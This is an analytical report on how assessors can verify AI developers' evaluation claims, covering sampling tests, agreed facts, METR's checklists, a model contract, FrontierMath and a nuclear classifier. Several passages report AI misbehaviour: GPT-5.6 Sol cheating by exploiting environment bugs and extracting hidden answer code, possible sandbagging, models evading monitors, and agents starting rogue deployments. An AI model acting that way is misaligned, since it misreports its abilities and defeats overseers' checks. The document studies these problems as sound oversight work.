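In this version, the holder gives only the total for the whole sample, such as 300 harmful replies among 1,537. The holder then splits the sample in half and states a total for each half. The checker confirms that the two totals add up to 300, picks one half at random, and asks the holder to split it the same way. After about 11 splits, one item is left. The checker grades it and compares the grade with the holder's claim. If the overall total is wrong by 5% of the sample, a run will end in a mismatch at least 5% of the time on average. The checker repeats the process many times and accepts the claim if the share of mismatches is no more than g/2.

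Honest disagreement makes this test harder in two ways. An honest holder will produce mismatches at a rate of up to κ, and up to κ of a dishonest holder's false total may happen to match the checker's stricter or looser standard. The usable gap therefore shrinks from g to g − 2κ. If g is 0.10 and κ is 0.03, the checker has to distinguish an honest holder with up to 3% mismatches from a dishonest one with at least 7%, a gap of 4 percentage points.

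| Mean mismatch κ | Honest holder: mismatches up to | Dishonest holder: mismatches at least | Usable gap | Work compared with κ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% | 0.08 | 1.6 times |
| 0.03 | 3% | 7% | 0.04 | 6.3 times |
| 0.04 | 4% | 6% | 0.02 | 25 times |
| 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 0 | The method fails |

At κ = 0.05, a checker may be unable to tell honest holders from dishonest ones. For yes-or-no grades, Couteau and colleagues prove that once g falls below 2κ, no method can tell them apart, however many items the checker reads. This is another case of the same-view argument. Clearer instructions for graders can therefore help more than a larger sample. Reducing κ from 0.03 to 0.01 cuts the work to a quarter.

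The paper's guarantees require a lot of grading in practice. With the constants in its main theorem on disagreement, a gap of 0.10, a mismatch of 0.03 and a 5% risk of error, the holder would have to grade 109,613 items and the checker 8,221. For a dataset of 10,000 transcripts, this would save the checker little work compared with reading them all. These constants make the proof simple and are probably far from the best possible. By an ordinary statistical calculation, roughly 300 rechecks are enough to distinguish a mismatch rate of 3% from one of 7%, if the holder's sample is large enough to ignore its sampling error.

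More seriously, the method assumes a value for κ and cannot verify it. A holder whose grades fail the test can say that the two sides disagree more often than they thought. The parties should therefore estimate κ by blind double grading before the holder makes its claim. Even then, κ may remain very uncertain. If the graders disagree on 9 of 300 pilot items, κ could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.6%, and at the upper end the test is worthless.

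The method also certifies the rate by the holder's own standard, so a developer that honestly applies a lenient view of what is harmful should pass. The checker learns that the developer reported its grades truthfully and that the checker's own rate would differ by at most κ, but not which standard is better.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

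METR had to decide how to score these attempts. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model succeeds honestly 40 times, fails 40 times and cheats 20 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. METR's results were much further apart:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
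| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The differences are so large partly because the longest tasks affect this kind of estimate the most. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

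METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and that its conclusions did not change, though OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public material.

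The three figures all come from the same runs, so more transcripts or more careful graders would not have made them agree. METR's standard rule predated the results, so nobody could accuse METR of choosing it to suit the model. But counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. The transcript of such an attempt usually cannot show which is true.

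## Agreed facts: what they bind and what they leave open

The parties can make a point an agreed fact, which binds them both, when further checking can't settle it, as with METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, or when it isn't worth checking further. Suppose a developer and an assessor agree, for the assessor's annual report, that fewer than 1% of the developer's 10,000 scores are wrong. The assessor then can't argue in that report that the share is 3%, even if it believes this. If 300 scores are in fact wrong, the agreement doesn't correct them, and neither party may raise the errors.

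Admissions and contractual warranties resemble agreed facts but have different effects. An admission comes from one side and binds only that side. If the developer admits that 300 scores are wrong, it can no longer deny this, but the assessor may still try to show that the number is 500. A contractual warranty is one party's promise that a fact is true. The other party remains free to dispute the fact and can claim compensation if it shows the fact is false.

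An assurance comes from the data holder. The checker makes a working assumption, such as "we assume that the developer did not train the model on these requests", and can drop it at any time. A settlement without admission, like the one between IntelliVision and the FTC, ends a dispute without establishing the facts.

| Statement | Whom it binds | For what purpose | Can evidence still contradict it? | What follows if it is false |
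| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed fact | Both parties | The one they state | Not between them, unless they or a court reopen it | It stands until someone reopens it |
| Admission in a lawsuit | The party that makes it | That lawsuit | Not by that party, unless the judge lets it withdraw | The party usually has to live with it |
| Warranty | The party that gives it | The contract | Yes | That party owes compensation |
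| Assurance | Nobody has to treat it as true | Whatever the checker uses it for | Yes | Anything from nothing to a large fine, depending on the law |
| Working assumption | Nobody | The checker's analysis | Yes | Conclusions that depend on it may fail |
| Settlement without admission | Both parties to its terms, neither to the facts | Ending the dispute | Yes | Nothing, because nobody agreed on the facts |

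### How US law treats them

Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one party to a US lawsuit can send the other a list of statements to admit or deny. A party that doesn't answer within 30 days has admitted them. It may answer that it doesn't know, but only after a reasonable inquiry. An admission settles the point for that lawsuit unless the judge lets the party withdraw it. Nobody can use the admission against that party in any other proceeding.

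A party that refuses to admit a fact may have to pay the other side's costs of proving it. This is useful when one side holds all the data. A developer that knows its 1,000 transcripts came from 1,050 runs can admit this at no cost, while the other side might have to spend heavily on experts and cloud computing to prove it.

In *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010), the US Supreme Court held a student group to a fact it had agreed to earlier in the lawsuit. A public law school in San Francisco had refused to recognise the Christian group, which excluded students who did not share its beliefs. Both sides signed a joint statement of facts, which said that the school required recognised groups to accept any student. The group later argued that the school applied its rules selectively. By five votes to four, the Court refused to consider this argument because it contradicted the joint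 statement. The Court ruled only on the accept-all policy described in the statement, and upheld it.

The four dissenters agreed that the statement bound the parties but thought it covered less than the majority did. In their view, when the group signed it in December 2005, it agreed only that the school had such a policy, not that the school was applying the policy when it turned the group down more than a year earlier. A clause saying when the policy applied might have prevented this disagreement. Evaluation data raises the same problem, because "the developer scores half-answers as failures" could be true of this month's scores and false of last year's.

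US prosecutors also use agreed facts in deferred prosecution agreements, where they charge a company but postpone the case, and drop it if the company meets certain conditions. The company accepts a written statement of facts. It usually promises not to contradict the statement in public, and lets the prosecutors use it as evidence if the company breaks the agreement. Most of these duties fall on the company, and the agreement usually binds only the prosecutors' office that signed it.

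Outside a lawsuit, an assessor and a developer have no judge to hold them to an agreed fact, so they need a contract that sets out what each may still dispute and what happens if the fact turns out to be false.

### METR's checklists and questionnaire

Nobody seems to have written such a contract for AI evaluation data, but METR's arrangements with developers come closest. METR's tests can mislead if the developer trained the model to hide what it can do, or withheld a tool that makes it much more capable. Test results alone may not show either, so METR asks the developer about both.

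METR first did this with an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises some of the answers. METR needed to assume, for example, that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information. OpenAI asserted that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had put no "direct training pressure" on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

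The public can read only the summary. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted further details and the specific language of the checklist. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers raised its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. According to the system card, the background information gave METR much higher confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. But METR believed that a sufficiently capable model could deliberately underperform on METR's tests, and that more dangerous models would need much more rigorous methods.

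For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR published a table listing its own assumptions beside OpenAI's assertions. METR said it had not independently verified the assertions and had assumed they were true for the assessment. OpenAI had taken five days to answer the most critical parts of the checklist.

Small differences in wording matter in such a table. In August, OpenAI asserted that no techniques or internal tools were known to improve the model's performance drastically. In November, it asserted that it had shared any such techniques with METR. The November statement can be true even if powerful tools exist, and it helps only if METR then used them. Another assertion in the November table, about how easily outsiders can monitor the model's reasoning, names GPT-5 instead of the new model. This is probably left over from the earlier table, but the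 same mistake in a binding agreement would commit the parties to a fact about the wrong model.

METR had projected how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months, and assumed that OpenAI might already have had a similar model 60 days before the release. For the assumption that this projection was reasonable, the table records only that OpenAI shared confidential information. METR found the information reassuring, but the entry contains no claim about the model for readers to check.

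METR could only partly test some of the assertions. It examined 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. The software that did part of this search had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial, so it could have missed some real ones. METR also tried the model with OpenAI's Codex software, which seemed to do worse than METR's setup.

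METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not make it very hard to shut down.

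METR's conclusion that monitoring was likely to work rests partly on what the companies told it. *Progress Report March* (2026) lists among its evidence "statements that these companies did not intentionally train AI reasoning to look legible". If a company had trained its model to write reasoning that looked harmless, its monitors might miss a dangerous plan. METR also had other evidence, such as tests of how well the models performed without written reasoning.

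The companies could not veto the Frontier Risk Report, but each could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, gave worrying answers and withdrew. The companies could also redact information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced some of its judgments and the pilot's design. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

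In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers on the questionnaire's key claims for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR took these reports as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. But it warned that fewer incidents in a future model might mean only that the model had learned to evade detection, which an assessor can't rule out without deep access to the company's systems.

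All these answers are assurances, which METR relies on as a working assumption. METR has not promised to treat them as true if contrary evidence appears, and it has not described any agreed penalty for a false answer. It also says the public should not treat its evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions.

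More recent arrangements replace some of the assurances with access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these in public.

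But the model's architecture remains off limits. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR relied on architecture information to conclude that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. To draw the same conclusion about a new Anthropic model, METR will presumably have to rely on what Anthropic says about the architecture.

### When an unchecked statement is credible

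The usual argument for trusting an assurance is that the holder knows the truth and would be foolish to lie. The second part depends on three numbers. Let G be what the holder gains from a lie, L what it loses if someone exposes the lie, and q the chance of exposure. If the holder keeps its gain either way, lying earns G − qL on average. A holder that cares only about money will therefore tell the truth if

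qL > G, or equivalently q > G/L

Suppose a developer can release its model earlier by falsely stating that it ran no other tests. The early release is worth €5 million, and exposure would cost €15 million. The statement is credible if the chance of exposure is above one third. On average, lying earns €2 million if the chance is 20% and loses €2.5 million if it is 50%.

A contract can lower this threshold by making the developer hand over its gain if someone exposes the lie. The condition is then qL > (1 − q)G, or q > G/(G + L), which is 25% in this example.

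The argument assumes the holder knows the truth, but sometimes it doesn't. On 11 November 2025, OpenAI told METR to treat a particular version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as final. The next day, it warned that a bug might have affected this version and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. OpenAI corrected itself quickly, but a developer that hasn't noticed a bug will sincerely deny that there is one. Engineers also know what behaviour they rewarded in training, but may not know what else the model learned from it.

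Penalties for deliberate lies don't reduce honest mistakes, but penalties for carelessness can, because they make it worthwhile for the developer to check. Suppose a €100,000 review of its logs would cut the chance that its statement is wrong from 10% to 2%. If a wrong statement has a 20% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the developer €15 million, the review saves it an average of 0.08 × 0.2 × €15 million, or €240,000, which is more than the review costs.

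The chance of exposure may also be very low. Say there is a 50% chance that an employee outside the small group responsible knows about the missing tests, a 20% chance that such an employee would speak up, and a 50% chance that the employee could prove it. Then q is 5%, and L would have to exceed €100 million to deter a lie worth €5 million.

Vague statements lower q further. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. A statement that nobody can disprove has a q of zero. Secrecy also lowers q. An OpenAI engineer who reads the public summary of the GPT-5 checklist may suspect that an answer was wrong, but can't be sure without the exact wording.

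The regulator can raise q by reading a fairly small random sample of transcripts. Suppose a developer states that none of its 10,000 transcripts contains working instructions for a weapon, when 1% of them do. A random sample of 41 has about a 34% chance of including at least one of the bad transcripts, which is enough to make the lie unprofitable if G is €5 million and L is €15 million. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take a sample of 299. The developer must know in advance that the regulator will sample, but not which transcripts it will draw. Sampling works much less well for rare defects. If only one of the 10,000 is bad, the regulator would have to read 3,334 transcripts to deter the lie equally well.

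Finally, the gain may be larger than any possible fine. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million for a provider with a turnover of up to €500 million. If the early release is worth €20 million to such a company, the fine can't deter a lie even if exposure is certain. The maximum rises with turnover, but so does the value of releasing a model a few months before a rival. L also includes lost customers and lawsuits, which the limit on fines doesn't affect. But the manager who signs the statement may receive a bonus and leave the company before anyone exposes the lie.

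A statement can be true even if the developer would benefit from lying, since many people are honest without the threat of a fine. How much the checker learns from a signature depends on how much less willing developers are to sign a false statement than a true one. Suppose the statement is true for 80% of developers, and 95% of them sign it. If 40% of the other developers also sign, a signed statement has about a 90% chance of being true. If only 5% of the others sign, the chance is about 99%.

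A refusal is also informative. If 40% of the others sign, the statement is true for only a quarter of the developers that refuse. METR can learn from a refusal even if the developer then withdraws silently, but the public can't.

### A model agreement

A short contract can separate the facts that a sample supports from those that the developer merely asserts. The following draft, between a developer and an outside assessor, concerns the developer's claim that its model refused 99% of the 10,000 dangerous requests.

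1. Unit. An item is one request, the model's single attempt at it, the full transcript and the score. Each rewording of a request is a separate item.
2. Cut-off date. The dataset consists of the 10,000 items that the developer holds at noon UTC on 1 March 2027. This agreement does not cover later items or attempts.
3. Fingerprint. By 6 p.m. that day, the developer gives the assessor the number of items and the root of a salted hash tree built from them. Schedule A contains the scoring rule.
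4. Sampling. On 3 March, both parties enter the numbers from that day's public lottery into the program in Schedule B, which selects 473 items. The developer opens them within ten days. Any item it does not open counts as wrongly scored.
5. Tolerance. Two graders check the scores independently under Schedule A, and a third, whom both parties name before the draw, decides any disagreement. If at most one score is wrong, clause 6 takes effect. Otherwise the parties agree on no error rate.
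6. Agreed fact. For the assessor's 2027 report, both parties treat it as true that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 scores are wrong under Schedule A.
7. Asserted facts. The developer states, after the search it describes in Schedule C, that it made no other attempts at these requests with this model before the cut-off date and did not train the model on them. The assessor does not agree to these statements, and marks them as unverified wherever it publishes them.
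8. Preclusion. In connection with that report, neither party may dispute clause 6 or claim that the sample does not represent the dataset, except under clause 9. Both remain free to argue about how dangerous the model is, and to give any evidence to a court or public authority.
9. Reopening. Until 1 March 2029, either party may reopen clause 6 if an opened item does not match the root, if new evidence shows that at least 100 scores are wrong, or if a statement in clause 7 is false. A party that finds such evidence tells the other within five days.
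10. Falsity. If a statement in clause 7 is false, the developer pays for a new assessment and corrects every publication in which it used the result. If it knew or should have known that the statement was false, it also pays the sum in Schedule D. If clause 6 is false only because of chance in the draw, it lapses and nobody pays.

The sample size of 473 comes from the earlier calculation. If 100 of the 10,000 scores are wrong, the dataset has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing. The agreed fact can therefore be false even if everyone is honest, so clause 10 covers bad luck separately.

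A dataset that satisfies the 1% limit can also fail. It would fail about 8% of the time with ten wrong scores among the 10,000, and about 69% of the time with 50. A developer that expects about 50 wrong scores should ask for a larger sample with more permitted errors.

Under clause 6, the parties have in effect agreed that the model complied with fewer than 2% of the requests, not that it refused 99% of them. The developer's scores show 100 failures, but up to 99 scores could be wrong. The true number of failures would be 199 if all 99 were failures scored as refusals, and one if they were all refusals scored as failures. An assessor that needs to show a compliance rate close to 1% would have to ask for a stricter tolerance.

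The statements in clause 7 concern history and completeness, which can't be settled from the 473 transcripts. If the parties agreed to them anyway, the assessor would give up the right to use a leaked training log in its own report and get no evidence in return. OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath is a similar kind of statement. Schedule C makes the developer's assertions somewhat more useful, because a developer that has to describe which logs it searched will find it harder to claim an honest mistake later.

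Preclusion in the draft binds both sides, while the order in *Concord v. Anthropic* bound only the data holder. An assessor with little bargaining power might prefer that only the developer be bound, because the assessor may later discover something it could not have known when it signed. The developer has little basis for claiming that its own data misled it.

The grounds for reopening should be limited, because clause 6 would settle nothing if any new doubt were enough. But there must be some grounds, or the developer would have a reason to hide bad evidence until the agreement was signed. METR (2026) followed a similar principle in its reviews of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report by promising a further review if the public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions.

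### Regulators and outsiders

A private litigant that concedes a fact usually risks only its own money, but a regulator acts for people who have no say in the agreement, such as those a dangerous model might harm. If the regulator promised to treat the error rate as below 1% for all purposes, and a former employee then showed that it was 10%, the regulator would have to break its promise or neglect its duty to those people.

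In the EU, a concession could also weaken the Commission's power to demand more data. If the Commission had already agreed that fewer than 1% of the scores were wrong, the developer could argue that the other 9,527 transcripts were no longer necessary to assess compliance.

A regulator can still use agreed facts for narrow purposes. For instance, it could agree to rely on the 1% figure when deciding whether to request more transcripts this year, but keep the right to change its mind if new evidence appears. It can accept admissions more freely than it can make concessions, because an admission binds only the developer. Deferred prosecution agreements work in much the same way.

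People who did not sign the agreement remain free to dispute everything in it. The Christian group was the only student group that signed the joint statement with the San Francisco law school, so another group could have sued the school and argued that it applied its policy selectively. Similarly, a customer or an injured user could challenge the developer's error rate in court and ask for the transcripts.

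Outsiders also have less reason to believe an agreed fact than the parties do. They may suspect that an assessor conceded too much to keep its access, and Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. The assessor can best answer this suspicion by publishing its evidence. For the agreement above, the evidence would include the scoring rule, the selected item numbers, the graders' results and as many of the 473 transcripts as are safe to release.

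How much an assessor may publish still depends largely on the developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of the company's August 2026 risk report and is based on that report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it didn't redact anything or cause the reviewers to change a conclusion.

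METR then assessed, with much deeper access, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that material had been redacted. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR for much of the reasoning, as METR had earlier relied on the checklist.

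## Tests kept secret from the developer

When an outside evaluator or a government writes the test, the developer is held responsible for failures on items it may never read. Suppose a government agency sends a model 400 secret dangerous requests, and the model passes if it complies with no more than eight (2%). The agency counts 11 failures and tells the developer only the total. If four of the 11 replies contained nothing worse than first-aid advice, only seven were real failures and the model should have passed, but the developer has no way to find this out.

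Secrecy prevents contamination and protects hazardous or classified material. It also stops the developer from adding a filter that blocks only the 400 requests.

But secrecy keeps the test from the party with the strongest motive to look for faults in it. The developer can't point out that an answer key is wrong, that a task is impossible with the tools provided, or that 150 of the 400 requests are about the same toxin. It also can't easily fix the model, because its engineers don't know whether the 11 failures involved toxins or computer viruses.

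### FrontierMath and its owner

The research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which Epoch kept unpublished. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's involvement in the benchmark became public the same day, through a footnote in Epoch's updated paper.

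In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but acknowledged that many of them did not know.

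OpenAI had the statements and solutions of most FrontierMath problems. Epoch was still finishing a holdout set, meaning items or answers that the evaluator withholds from a party that has seen the rest. OpenAI would receive the statements of these 50 problems but not the solutions. It had also promised not to train its models on the FrontierMath material, but The Decoder reported that this promise was only verbal. A written promise would have been just as hard to verify, though easier to enforce if a former employee later revealed a breach.

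Critics mostly accepted these facts but disputed how effective the safeguards were. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the holdout set an illusion, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. If each problem took three days at $1,000 a day, solving all 50 would cost $150,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

The post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* raised the possibility that access to the problems helped OpenAI even if it didn't train on them. For instance, a developer could test 20 trial versions of a model on the problems and continue with the best one. The developer would have kept its promise not to train on the problems, but the final score would probably overstate how well the model solves new ones. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath had guided the development of o3 at all.

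Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI's score was honest and that the company had no incentive to lie, but he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself on unseen problems. Romer replied that in a winner-take-all market, a lie only has to last until the company has an unbeatable lead. If he is right, even the certainty of being caught would do little to deter a company from lying, because it would lose little when caught.

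Outsiders could see when Epoch changed its paper, but not how OpenAI had used the problems. Romer wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that Epoch published its own results in April 2025, and that o3 did worse than OpenAI had claimed.

A lower score does not prove that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI had also reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, while Epoch measured 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment from Epoch suggesting that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing time or a different selection of problems. To isolate the effect of exposure, one evaluator has to run the same model in the same way on seen and unseen problems.

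### What a holdout set can detect

The margin of error for the gap between the two scores depends on the model's overall score, p, and the numbers of seen and unseen problems, n₁ and n₂:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

If a model scores about 25% on a test with 250 seen problems and 50 unseen ones, the 95% margin of error on the difference between its seen and unseen scores is about 13 percentage points. A ten-point gap, such as 27% on the seen problems and 17% on the unseen ones, could therefore easily be due to chance. Even if exposure raised the score by ten points, this comparison would detect the effect only about three times in ten.

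The small number of unseen problems causes most of the uncertainty. With 10,000 seen problems and 50 unseen ones, the margin of error would still be 12 points. Splitting 300 problems equally between seen and unseen would reduce it to about ten points. A margin of five points would require roughly 576 problems in each group, almost four times the total OpenAI commissioned.

The two groups must also be equally hard. FrontierMath now has three tiers of problems that are ordinary by its own standards and a fourth of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 problem statements in Tiers 1–3 but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions for the other 20. Romer's objection therefore applies to the 53 problems in the lower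 tiers for which OpenAI had only the statements, but not to the 20 withheld in Tier 4.

The table shows how two OpenAI models did on each group. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and tier | Solutions with OpenAI | Solutions held out | Gap | Chance of a gap this large by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points | About 20% |
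| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | −30 points | About 7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 | −32 points | About 3% |

The last column uses Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples, and assumes that the groups are equally hard and that exposure has no effect. In Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction that exposure would produce but is too small to prove anything. In Tier 4, both models did worse on the problems that OpenAI had. Since seeing a problem in advance is unlikely to make it harder, the 20 held-out problems are probably easier, which could hide a benefit of exposure. For example, if the held-out problems were easy enough to produce a 40-point gap alone, a gap of 30 points would mean that exposure had added ten points to the score on the others.

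An evaluator can reduce this problem by finishing all the items before choosing the holdout set at random. It can also test models from other companies, which have seen neither the held-out items nor the rest. If a rival's model also does 30 points better on the held-out items, the difference in difficulty explains the whole gap. But with only 20 held-out items, this comparison would also be very imprecise.

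A holdout set also becomes less secret with use. After running into technical problems, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the held-out problem statements passed through OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could in principle have kept them, though it would still have needed to find the solutions.

The June 2026 correction removed 12 problems, so the exact split has probably changed. Epoch now states that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, which would fit 40 correct answers on the 41 remaining private problems. If the score covers all 41, the model also solved nearly every held-out problem, so access to the others cannot explain the result. But when a model solves almost everything, comparing its scores on the held-out problems and the ones OpenAI can access can no longer show whether access helped.

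### Errors in 42% of the problems

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, it released a corrected version. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same.

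Epoch had looked for errors before. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. If those 35 were a random sample, the eight faults would suggest a defect rate between about 10% and 40%. The later figure is slightly above that range. Either the earlier reviewers missed some errors, or the later ones counted more kinds of fault.

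Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were public, also had many wrong answers, so secrecy did not create these errors. But outsiders found flaws in that exam within the year, while FrontierMath's errors remained for about 19 months. OpenAI's rivals had a good reason to look for errors, because each wrong answer key could make their models lose a point, but Epoch couldn't show them the problems without OpenAI's permission.

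Releasing a small random sample of problems would probably have exposed the errors. With errors in 42% of the problems, a random sample of ten would have included at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time. Someone would still have had to recognise the fault, and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours or even days to solve. Epoch has made 12 problems public, which is enough to show what the tasks look like. Unless Epoch chose them at random before checking them, they are little evidence of the error rate in the rest.

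### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wanted a classifier, software that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, to detect people using Claude to develop nuclear weapons. They had to test it without telling each other everything they knew, because the NNSA had to protect classified knowledge and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

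Anthropic describes how they built a test that both could see:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment.
2. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list, and supplied example prompts.
3. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless.
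4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and gave the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, none of them from real conversations. The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

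These percentages imply that about 73% of the 300 prompts were concerning, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. With so few, finding no false alarms rules out only false-alarm rates above about 4%, with 95% confidence. A much lower rate could still matter in ordinary use, where dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose Claude's users have a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 100 dangerous ones. If the classifier catches 95 of the dangerous ones but flags 1% of the harmless ones, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be real.

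The classifier made false alarms once Anthropic started using it on a share of real conversations. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic identified these mistakes with software that reviews several flagged conversations together. But the classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it. Unless Anthropic held some out for the final test, the 94.8% figure probably overstates the classifier's performance.

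Even with a perfect score, Anthropic could not tell whether the NNSA left out warning signs that were too secret to share, and the NNSA could not tell how closely the artificial prompts resemble real conversations.

### Contesting a secret test under EU law

The nuclear test was a joint project, and no fine depended on it. If a regulator punishes a developer for failing a secret test, the developer needs a fair chance to show that the test was wrong.

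The developer can object, without reading any items, that the result may be due to chance. In the example of the 400 requests, a model that complies with exactly 2% of all such requests would still fail 11 or more of the 400 about 18% of the time. If the legal limit applies to the model's behaviour in general, 11 failures are therefore weak evidence that the model exceeds it. The developer can object to the answer keys or the grading only if someone on its side sees the items.

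Under the EU's procedural regulation, the outside lawyers and technical experts who may read the European Commission's unredacted file may not be employed by the provider or tell it what the documents contain. The Commission may require them to read some or all of the documents on its premises. Within a week of getting access, they can ask for a version that the provider may see. The Commission grants such requests only exceptionally, when the version is indispensable to the provider's defence. The provider has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

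For a small test, this may be enough. The experts could start with the 11 requests that the model failed, which two chemists might read in a day. They would need the other 389 only to challenge the test's coverage. But they could not ask the provider's engineers, who know the model best, about a particular reply without revealing its contents.

It is also unclear whether the provider's experts would always see the test items. The regulation does not specify whether items the Commission writes itself count as internal documents, which it can withhold. A provider could reasonably argue that a test becomes evidence once the Commission relies on its result. The Commission might reply that it only needs to disclose the score and a description of the method. If the Commission won that argument, the provider could not check the grading.

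A secret test could also delay a release before the provider has any right under this regulation to see the evidence. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, but the provider gets access to the file only after the preliminary findings. Acting this quickly may be justified when a model could help someone build a weapon, but it makes the quality of the test more important.

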